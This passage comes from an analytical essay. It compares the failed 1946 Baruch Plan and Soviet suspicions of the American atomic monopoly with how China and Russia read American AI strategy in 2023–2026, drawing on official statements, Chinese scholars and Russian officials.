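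Western delegates saw the weakness in a ban without inspection. The Dutch diplomat Eelco van Kleffens reminded the commission that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas warfare in 1925, but that all the major states had kept researching and stockpiling gas (*Soviet's Proposal*, newspaper report, Papers Past, July 1946). Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Washington that the Soviet plan was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue of inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

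Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which mattered less. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, by war if necessary, whatever the Council's voting rules. Wallace thought the order of steps was the real problem. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

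Soviet diplomats shifted a little under criticism. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that their position looked weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The two men wanted a credible alternative that would deny the Americans any political gain from the monopoly. Holloway, who tells this story from the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, does not take it as a sign that either man expected or wanted an agreement.

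At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

### Why Moscow saw an attempt to freeze the monopoly

The vote helps to explain the Soviet objection. Moscow could count on only its own vote and Poland's in a body that decided by majority. Skobel'tsyn expected that any international control organisation would probably be under American control. If such a majority ran an authority with the sole right to study atomic explosives, the Soviet programme would have had to stop while the United States kept its bombs for an indefinite transition.

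Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave the fullest private statement of how Moscow read American aims. His telegram of 27 September 1946 (*Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*) describes the campaign against the United Nations veto but does not mention the Baruch Plan. Novikov argued that without the veto the United Nations would become an "Anglo-American private domain". He supported his claim that Washington sought world domination with facts anyone could check. The military budget was $13 billion, more than ten times its 1938 level, and official plans provided for 228 bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific. Many of these sites were thousands of kilometres from American territory, which he took as proof of aggressive intent.

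Novikov also drew on the American press. He reported public talk of a "third war" and of using the atomic bomb, and treated Wallace's resignation that September as the final defeat of those who wanted to cooperate. Some of this was perceptive, but an analyst looking for hostility could also find it in a writer who was arguing for a more workable deal. Novikov described Lippmann as calling almost openly for a strike on the Soviet Union, three months after Lippmann had publicly criticised Baruch's stand on the veto.

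Novikov's telegram is weaker evidence of sincere belief than it looks. The historian Mark Atwood Lawrence explains in *After WWII* that Moscow ordered it after obtaining George Kennan's "long telegram", a secret American cable about Soviet behaviour. Novikov may have written what his superiors wanted to read. Molotov underlined passages in Novikov's telegram, so it at least shows which interpretation of the United States Soviet leaders welcomed.

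Soviet officials made the same argument in public. Molotov told the UN General Assembly on 29 October 1946 that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". On 14 February 1947 Gromyko called the hope of a lasting monopoly an "illusion" and complained that the Americans were using continued bomb production to apply political pressure (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). Three weeks later he objected that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs (Papers Past, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*).

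These speeches were propaganda, but the fears in them had some basis. Inspectors who located Soviet atomic plants would also have identified targets for American bombers, and a closed police state had its own reasons to keep foreigners out. Some American officials also gave Moscow grounds for suspicion by calling the bomb "the winning weapon" and expecting it to bring diplomatic leverage. Baruch said in his speech that a country would need "more than words" before it gave up "any winning weapons". He was talking about the United States, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about giving up its chance to build a bomb.

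### Armies, allies and the peace campaign

While Soviet scientists worked on the bomb, Stalin relied on conventional forces. He cut the Red Army from about 500 divisions to 175 after the war but gave the remaining ones more firepower and mobility. The Western powers had 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and 400,000 troops elsewhere in Western Europe, excluding Britain. American planners assumed that in a general war the Soviet Union would overrun much of Europe and hold it for at least a year. Western Europe was therefore a kind of hostage, because the United States could bomb Soviet cities but could not protect its allies from a Soviet invasion. The Soviet Union also improved its radar, jet fighters and anti-aircraft guns so that fewer bombers would get through.

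*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* reports that Stalin and Molotov attached little importance to atomic bombs in a full-scale war. This may have been partly bravado, since they were spending enormous sums to get one, but it was also a defensible military judgement because the American stockpile held so few bombs.

The American monopoly did not stop Moscow from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe over the same years. Novikov had described the Soviet troops in Germany and other former enemy countries as a guarantee that nobody would use those countries to attack the Soviet Union again, and had counted the friendly governments from Poland to Bulgaria as another source of strength. In September 1947 the Soviet Union created the Cominform to coordinate the European communist parties, and in February 1948 communists took full control of Czechoslovakia. That June, Soviet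 forces blockaded West Berlin, even though only the United States had the bomb. The monopoly did not cause the Soviet bloc, since Stalin had reasons unrelated to the bomb, including two German invasions within thirty years, and his troops had been in the region since before Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union aimed its peace campaign at Western opinion. It did not yet have atomic weapons, so it lost nothing by demanding that nobody use them. Gromyko told the Security Council that atomic weapons could only be weapons of aggression, since their main victims would be women, children, the old and the sick. In September 1947 Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, devoted much of a General Assembly speech to American "instigators of a new war", and in April 1949 a Soviet-backed peace congress met in Paris. Some American officials worried that more public discussion of the bomb's destructiveness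 would make it harder to mobilise Americans for war.

### The test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, which surprised most American military and intelligence planners. One war plan, Pincher, had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and people in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they could not make a suitcase.

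Better forecasts were available from the start. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. Those who doubted Soviet ability relied heavily on the belief that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore and the means to exploit poor ore quickly, but they were wrong about what it could obtain.

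Overconfidence made American officials less willing to offer attractive terms, because they thought they had plenty of time. It may also have helped to keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe write that officials might have pushed harder for a strike if they had known how fast the Soviet programme was moving. Generals including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening it with atomic attack unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The government never adopted such a policy. The public was tired of war, the stockpile held only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and planners did not know where many of the targets were.

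### Whether any offer could have succeeded

Stalin ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan's terms cannot have caused it. At most, better terms might have persuaded Stalin to stop, and most historians doubt it. Holloway cites Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

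Gromyko's remark supports two explanations. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma and no offer would have helped. If he built one because he was sure Truman would keep the American bombs, they may have been in a trust dilemma, and an offer that convinced him otherwise might have changed his decision. No one tested the second possibility, because the United States never proposed to give up its bombs early.

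Holloway also asks whether Stalin would have bargained less harshly over Europe if the Americans had kept him better informed about the bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Moscow about it. Stalin's spies were already reporting on the project, so he would have learned little about the bomb itself from an official disclosure. The disclosure would have mattered as evidence of American intentions, but a ruler as suspicious as Stalin might have dismissed it.

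The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, put more weight on the problem of transition. Only the United States had the bomb, and mutual mistrust was growing, so it was very hard to design a sequence of steps that left neither side exposed. They also doubt that Roosevelt would have done better if he had lived, because they think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt was at the end of his. Zubok puts more weight on Stalin, and speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

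Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They stress a conflict between transparency and security: inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the regime's survival. They think agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or two powers of equal strength. Their argument is persuasive for 1946 but less convincing as a general rule about powerful technologies because, as they acknowledge, it rests on a single case in which one large shock could have changed the result.

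A narrower agreement might have required less of both sides. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single international monopoly, and cites the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957. But that agency, which grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, was created after both sides had the bomb, so it does not show that Stalin would have accepted partial measures before he had the bomb.

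### What carries over to AI

The problem of sequence is the one that applies most directly to AI. A bloc that asked China to open its data centres or accept limits first, and promised to share benefits or give up its advantage later, would repeat the order of the Baruch Plan. China would have the same reasons to refuse as the Soviet Union did, especially if the bloc's members held a majority in whatever body enforced the deal.

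The Manhattan Project was a state secret, although physicists everywhere knew the basic science, whereas AI research is more international and much of it is public. A rival can therefore follow its general direction without a spy like Klaus Fuchs, though the most valuable weights and techniques still attract thieves. A rival would most like to know what the leader intends to do with its lead, and even Stalin's excellent spies could not settle that question about the United States.

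Private firms would complicate any American offer to limit AI. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and could propose to hand them over. Today American companies own the frontier models and sell access to them across the economy, so Washington would have to restrict its own industry before it could promise other states restraint. Both sides also have more to lose because AI already earns money, whereas atomic power was not yet a business when Baruch spoke.

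The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, whereas Chinese AI models trail the American frontier by months. Compute is harder to copy than a model, and rivals may take longer to match it than the Soviet Union took to match the bomb. But American planners once expected a uranium shortage to hold the Soviet Union back, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that rest on a single scarce input. A chip shortage may still be a greater obstacle, because a few bombs needed only a limited stock of ore, while a country at the AI frontier needs a continuing supply of better chips.

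The largest difference is that China and Russia already have nuclear weapons and can retaliate against the United States itself, whereas Stalin faced the monopoly with an army. This should make an AI lead less frightening to them than the bomb was to him, unless they come to believe that AI could disarm them. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state can survive a first strike and retaliate, while AI has no obvious point after which further gains matter less. A Chinese planner today therefore cannot be sure that catching up once would be enough, whereas a Soviet planner in 1946 could expect one successful test to end the worst of the danger.

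## How China reads the strategy

Outsiders have to infer the Chinese leadership's view of the American AI strategy from indirect evidence, because they have no private records like the cables between Stalin and Molotov, which historians can compare with Soviet speeches of the 1940s. Official statements show the position the government wants to defend in public. Chinese scholars and advisers write more freely, and their work shows which interpretations circulate among people with access to officials, but not which ones the leaders accept. Foreign analysts infer the leaders' beliefs from wording, spending and decisions, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same document.

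### Official statements from 2023 to 2026

China set out its public position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the same month Washington widened its chip export controls. China opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. It also objected to states using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers. The text did not name the United States, but it was the obvious target.

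The foreign ministry still uses much of this language. On 5 June 2026 its spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the property of a few powerful states and should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented the remark as a reply to Western "hype" and quoted the economist Liu Gang as saying that Chinese and American companies still work together on research, robotics and open-source software. On 16 July another spokesperson, Lin Jian, repeated the 2023 complaint about barriers in blunter terms, saying that China "opposes drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026).

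Both spokespeople objected to exclusion, but neither accused the United States of seeking overwhelming military power, the part of the American proposals that would threaten China most. The complaint about exclusion suited the audience, because governments that want chips and models can easily share a grievance about blockades, and Lin spoke on the eve of the Shanghai conference at which China launched WAICO, its own international AI organisation. The statements are therefore good evidence of how China wants to present the dispute, but they reveal little about what its leaders fear.

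### What Chinese scholars and advisers write

Sun Chenghao, who heads the US-Europe programme at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, offers an explanation for why officials avoid the language of a race. In a 2026 Carter Center interview, *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, he recalls that Beijing spent decades trying to keep competition from defining its relations with Washington, because China needed time, stability and access to the world economy. The trade war and technology restrictions of Trump's first term convinced a growing number of Chinese policymakers that "competition is here, whether China likes it or not". Officials still hesitate to accept "strategic competition" as the sole description of the relationship because they think this would make it easier to slide into all-out confrontation. If Sun is right, Mao Ning was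 rejecting an American way of talking about the contest and may well have believed that the contest exists.

Sun describes American aims more harshly than the spokespeople did. He sees a "techno-political complex" in which the US government, technology companies, investors and security agencies increasingly act together to control what everyone else depends on, such as advanced chips, the data centres that train AI, critical software and technical standards. A tariff can be lifted fairly quickly, but Sun expects this arrangement to last because it joins so many institutions. He reports a growing Chinese belief that the United States has stopped competing within globalisation and is trying to "reengineer globalization itself" to preserve its technological primacy. He adds that this belief shapes China's response whether or not Washington would recognise the description.

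The America Sun describes, however, is not much like the democratic bloc in Amodei's essays. Sun reads the Trump administration's National Security Strategy of November 2025 as narrowing the rivalry to economics, technology and a few flashpoints such as Taiwan. He sees no comprehensive ideological struggle in it and thinks it makes support for allies more conditional. A reader who accepted this account would worry less about a crusade for democracy and more about a single power using its allies to stay ahead.

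Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) shows how Chinese analysts might interpret an American concession. Three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre wrote it after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. But the US government wanted a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. The Fudan researchers conclude that Washington wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable supply of advanced compute. They say the American debate follows a "binary logic" of preserving dominance and preventing China from catching up. The H200 sales did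 little to change their view of American motives, though an American could cite those sales as evidence against containment.

The Fudan researchers also paid close attention to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Bessent wanted to build American values into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world". The researchers took this as an ambition to write global rules from a position of strength. But they also thought Washington had begun to treat China as a peer and wanted to keep the competition from becoming an open-ended arms race. Their article is junior academic work, but it is a useful example of how analysts can see both a drive for dominance and room for talks in the same American policy.

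Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing, has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry and the state planning commission. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach to a Daoist search for immortality. He writes that Americans expect general-purpose models to reach a sudden enlightenment, the "singularity", after which AI would improve itself ever faster. In his account, they hope this would let them deliver a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for a more advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one. Di understands the theory of a decisive advantage well but does not believe it. He suspects that AI may keep approaching the singularity without reaching it, and expects the AI investment bubble to burst by 2030.

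Di wants China to compete through third countries, meaning states in neither side's core. He argues that data and cash flow will eventually matter more than chips, so the winner will be the country whose AI serves most of the six billion people outside China and the United States. He says China should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get its systems adopted, including military ones, and accept losses at first if necessary. He likens the free release of Chinese models to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists gained strength in the periphery before taking on the centre.

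This ambitious plan would alarm Washington, but it does not call for attacks on American projects or a desperate sprint to AGI. It depends on Di being right that progress will be gradual, and some of his evidence is outdated. He cited companies that found AI coding less efficient than human programmers, but within five months the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code.

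### Chinese replies to the American proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*). China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, reported experts' opinion that the commission's report made Washington seem weak and defensive, rather than warning of a new arms race. It presented the AI project as one of several hostile measures, alongside a proposal to end China's normal trading status. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers, so it had good reason to sound unimpressed.

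Direct Chinese replies to Amodei's essays are hard to find. The Fudan researchers did discuss Anthropic's paper on competition to 2028, noting that the company released it on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting. They summarised its warning that loopholes could let Chinese laboratories close the gap, and captioned a picture of it as a call for measures "to slow China's AI development". They discussed it together with a White House memorandum on the copying of American models, the MATCH bill on chipmaking equipment and a television interview with the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. They thus treated a company's policy paper as part of the evidence for what Washington wants, even though the US government had just approved chip sales that conflicted with Anthropic's argument.

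### Containment, overextension or fear of losing

Sun and the Fudan researchers describe an effort to keep China behind. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province whom Asia Times (2026) quoted in July, goes further and argues that the United States wants global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. These views are good evidence that Chinese commentators see a bid for lasting primacy, but weaker evidence that they see a bid for the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner describes. In July 2026 Trump said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win", which gives them a more authoritative statement to interpret than an essay.

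Other Chinese commentary describes a weaker America. Di's forecast of a bursting bubble is one example, and Sun notes that the war in Iran reminded Chinese analysts that the United States has "global liabilities" and cannot simply turn its attention to Asia. Phar Kim Beng and Yu-wai Vic Li, academics in Malaysia and Britain, argued in Malay Mail in May 2026 that Beijing sees a country exhausting itself through financial speculation and simultaneous confrontations, and may see no need to defeat it directly. Their argument is plausible, but they name no Chinese official or strategist who holds this view. Sun is more careful, and doubts that Chinese analysts will conclude from the Iran war that Washington has given up its long-term focus on China.

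A third interpretation appeared before the Washington summit of September 2026. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A Global Times commentary of 26 July said that America's "panic makes sense", given the strength of Chinese open models. It argued that Washington no longer expected to defeat China in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections and would return to containment afterwards.

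Two months earlier, Bessent had given the opposite explanation for the talks, saying that China was interested because America was ahead. Each side was telling its own public that the other had come to the talks out of weakness. Such claims are easy to make, and they leave both governments little room to concede anything.

Commentators can hold all of these views at once, since a declining power may try harder to contain its rival. But the views imply different policies. If America is exhausting itself, China should avoid a clash and keep building. If Washington is negotiating out of fear, China should wait for better terms. Leaders would have reason to take large risks, such as sabotage or war, only if they thought the American lead could soon become irreversible, and whether they think so depends on what they believe about AGI.

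### Whether Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage

The debate starts with how to translate the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a program that does one task. Analysts who find the term in an official document therefore disagree about whether it refers to a plan to match human intelligence or to support for tools such as chatbots.

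Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues in *Does China care about AGI?* that Beijing is not racing. Chan finds that Chinese policymakers treat AI like electricity or the internet, a technology that will improve many industries over a long period. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that the Communist Party has built AGI into its plans since 2017. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab takes a middle position, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will transform the world. The table sets out how these and other analysts interpret the main documents.

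| Document or meeting | Evidence of commitment to AGI | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **2017 AI development plan** | Jamestown Foundation: it made general intelligence a core research target | Chan: it mentions AGI theory once, in passing |
| **2023 Politburo meeting** | The readout called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* | A follow-up article in *People's Daily* contrasted it with specialised AI |
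| **April 2025 Politburo study session** | Jamestown Foundation: Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable | The official account does not mention AGI |
| **August 2025 "AI+" plan** | Jamestown Foundation: it tied agents and large models to national targets up to 2035 | Chan: it concerns applications and does not refer directly to AGI |
| **March 2026 Five-Year Plan** | Qian: it lists AGI separately from general-purpose models | Qian: AGI is missing from the executive summary |

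The *People's Daily* article is less reassuring than sceptics suggest. In the passage Chan translates, the newspaper equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that reasons like a human and solves new problems creatively. The Five-Year Plan is stronger evidence, because its drafters used both terms and so presumably meant different things by them. The plan appeared a month after Chan's essay, but Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that AGI was still not Chinese policymakers' goal.

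The Jamestown Foundation's argument has a different weakness. It counts almost any official support for agents, large models or basic research as pursuit of AGI, so almost any Chinese AI policy would qualify. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, also lists the national government among those that share the goal of AGI. The Wire China calls it a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on economic uses that China is "not AGI-pilled", and cites two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Those models are evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do, but much weaker evidence of what Xi expects.

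A government can want AGI without believing that the first country to build it will dominate the rest, and Chan finds little of that belief in China. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a Beijing meeting that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to require a body. Qian describes their favoured route, in which a robot acts in the physical world, learns from the results and improves its model. This process would be far slower than the American vision of software that writes better software. Someone who believed in it would not expect an American lead of one or two years in language models to be decisive.

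But Qian warns against relying too much on this difference. Theories of AGI tend to favour whatever a country already has, which for China means factories and robots rather than chips. Chinese laboratories also do what Americans would call self-improvement, but they don't use the term. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described the project in the official language of AI adoption.

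Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute makes the best case that China's leaders fear a decisive American advantage. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of reactions to the April 2025 study session, he describes an "increasing sense" in Beijing that the United States intends to reach AGI first, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. He interprets Xi's call for independent chips and software as a response to what the leadership probably sees as an existential threat. But after three years of export controls, Beijing would want its own chips even without that fear. Two other contributors read the session differently. Kristy Loke concluded that China thinks it can win through AI adoption, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed, with no mention even of large language models.

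China's use of resources also suggests that it is not sprinting to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate based on evidence from early 2025, the sceptic points to an industry ministry programme for "AGI" whose projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among many small sites. Chan adds that a government racing to AGI would have hurried to import H200 chips, but Beijing held them back. Its security officials worried more about dependence on American hardware than about a delay in training models, which would be an odd priority if China's leaders thought the next two years would be decisive.

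Their view may have started to change in 2026. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, only to selected users. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated the model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting access. They then began to worry that American companies could develop such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. This is close to the one-sided cyber advantage that Fearon considered dangerous, and officials could worry about it without believing in AGI.

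On this evidence, Chinese leaders want more general AI and fear particular American capabilities, but they probably do not yet expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage. This is a fragile basis for stability, because a dramatic demonstration could change their minds as fast as Hiroshima changed Stalin's. Di's essay shows that at least one well-connected adviser already knows what Americans hope the technology will do.

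### "Super intelligence" at the September 2026 summit

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments seemed to adopt the vocabulary of the American debate. Trump told the United Nations that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its documents. After the Washington summit he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). The White House then announced that both sides had agreed to use it and would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

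The Chinese account was different. Asked about the term "super intelligence", a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as translated in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) also said that China respected the American choice, and reported no Chinese decision to adopt the term. The Chinese list of summit results, in HKCNA's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), still used the ordinary word for artificial intelligence to describe the new dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents.

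Trump was also renaming the whole technology, including systems far below human ability, so even full Chinese agreement would not have shown that Xi had come to believe in superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed people. The episode shows only that Beijing was willing to humour the president over a word.

### Why public statements may hide or exaggerate fear

A frightened government has reasons to sound calm. If Chinese officials admitted that an American lead frightened them, they would confirm that the lead gives Washington leverage. Molotov avoided the same admission in London in 1945. They would also undercut China's AI sales to third countries, which want a supplier that expects to keep up. And if China were racing in secret, it would want Washington to relax. In ChinaTalk's debate, the character who believes China is racing uses this argument to dismiss Vice Premier Ding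 Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition".

Chan replies that a government trying to hide a race would stop its executives from talking about AGI, and that Chinese executives talk about it constantly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 25-minute talk on the path to AGI and beyond. This is a fair objection to the idea of a hidden programme, but it doesn't settle whether leaders are hiding fear, because a company's ambitions don't show how the Politburo rates the American threat.

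Officials can also gain by exaggerating, because complaints about blockades win sympathy abroad and help justify large subsidies for chipmakers at home. Qian describes state-backed researchers who present their AGI projects as contributions to the AI+ plan because that is what the government funds. A scholar who wants officials to listen may likewise shape an account of American hostility to suit them, as Novikov perhaps did in 1946. Some of what looks like concealment may not be, because Chinese academics and executives often mean different things by AGI and speak only for themselves, as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* points out.

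Actions that require sacrifice are therefore better evidence than words. Chan would take notice if Beijing suddenly rushed to import American chips, took over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, or moved from open models to closed ones. The last may already be under discussion. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close them. Such restrictions could mean Chinese leaders now saw AI as a decisive strategic asset, but they could also be an ordinary response to American export controls.

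## How Russia reads the strategy and what it can do

Unlike Chinese leaders, Russian leaders cannot expect to stay within months of the American AI frontier, so they worry less about who wins the race than about depending on the winner. Russia's large nuclear arsenal also gives them a particular reason to fear American AI and some dangerous ways to respond to it.

### From "ruler of the world" to the "button"

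In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (Vanian, 2022). This sounds much like Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance", but Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned. *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022) describes how sanctions hobbled Putin's plans.

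Putin's later warnings were more about foreign influence. In November 2023, at the AI Journey conference of the state-owned bank Sber, he called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous. Officials began to speak of "sovereign" AI, meaning models that Russia develops and controls itself. In *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025), the independent outlet T-invariant ties this policy closely to the armed forces, although Putin had spoken of economic rivalry.

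Putin returned to the subject at the same conference on 26 November 2026, saying Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. He wanted Russia to set its own safety and behaviour requirements for its models and proposed updating the national AI strategy through 2036.

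Russian outlets disagreed about whether Putin still believed his 2017 remark that the leading country in AI would rule the world. RBC's *Putin Revised His Words About the "Ruler of the World"* (2026) emphasised his statement that even the newest AI does not guarantee superiority, because people and machines also have to work well together. Infox's *Leading Country in AI Will Become Ruler of the World* (2026) reported that he repeated the old warning and reminded the audience that he had given it ten years earlier. He may believe both, but a president whose country lacks the newest models has an obvious reason to play down their importance. A week earlier, he had claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI, but RT's brief report, *Putin Declares Russia's Global Advantage in AI* (2026), included no explanation of the claim.

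The foreign ministry has been more direct about American aims. China said it respected Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", but Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, objected. In Vesti's *Foreign Ministry Reacts to Trump's New Name for AI* (2026), he said the change departed from human control over important decisions and was part of an American effort to entrench technological dominance.

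Alimov's complaints extend to China. In July he called the concentration of 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity in the United States and China alarming, according to RT's *Alimov Calls Concentration of 90% of AI Capacity in Two Countries Alarming* (2026). The next day Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) reported his demand that AI serve all countries instead of a narrow circle of states and corporations, a circle that by his own figures includes China.

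### The fear of a disarming strike

Moscow has long argued that American missile defences threaten its ability to retaliate, even though they could never stop a full Russian attack, because they would only have to stop the warheads that survived an American first strike. For illustration, if Russia had 1,000 warheads ready and the United States could intercept 20, the defences would barely reduce a full attack but could stop a retaliatory strike if only 20 warheads survived.

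| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 |
| 98% | 20 | 0 |

AI could improve both parts of such an attack by finding more of Russia's forces and guiding interceptors better. In the example, raising the share of forces destroyed from 95 to 98 per cent eliminates Russia's retaliation. Fearon's doubts about such a strike still apply, but Russian planners cannot count on American leaders sharing them.

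This argument has shaped Russian policy before. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and in March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems as Russia's answer. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, as deeply destabilising. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical sites in a way that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. An AI-assisted cyberattack on command networks might meet that condition.

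Putin's and Alimov's reported statements in 2026 are about dependence, values and exclusion, and do not mention a disarming strike. The claim that Moscow fears AI could enable one is therefore an inference from its older arguments. The inference is reasonable because Aschenbrenner has publicly predicted such a strike capability.

### Why Russia cannot race alone

If Alimov's figure is right, Russia shares the remaining tenth of the world's AI capacity with Europe, the Gulf states, Japan and everyone else. It cannot make the advanced chips that frontier AI requires, and relies on smuggled or Chinese components for its more sophisticated systems, according to World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that even the Delta Sprut XL, a computer Russia presents as its own, uses smuggled AI chips. Putin announced an "AI headquarters"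 in November 2025 to speed up domestic development, but it cannot supply the hardware Russia lacks.

Russian models are also weak in Russian. In late 2025 the best of them ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported this ranking and also said that Stanford University placed Russia 28th of 36 countries for the strength of its AI industry and research.

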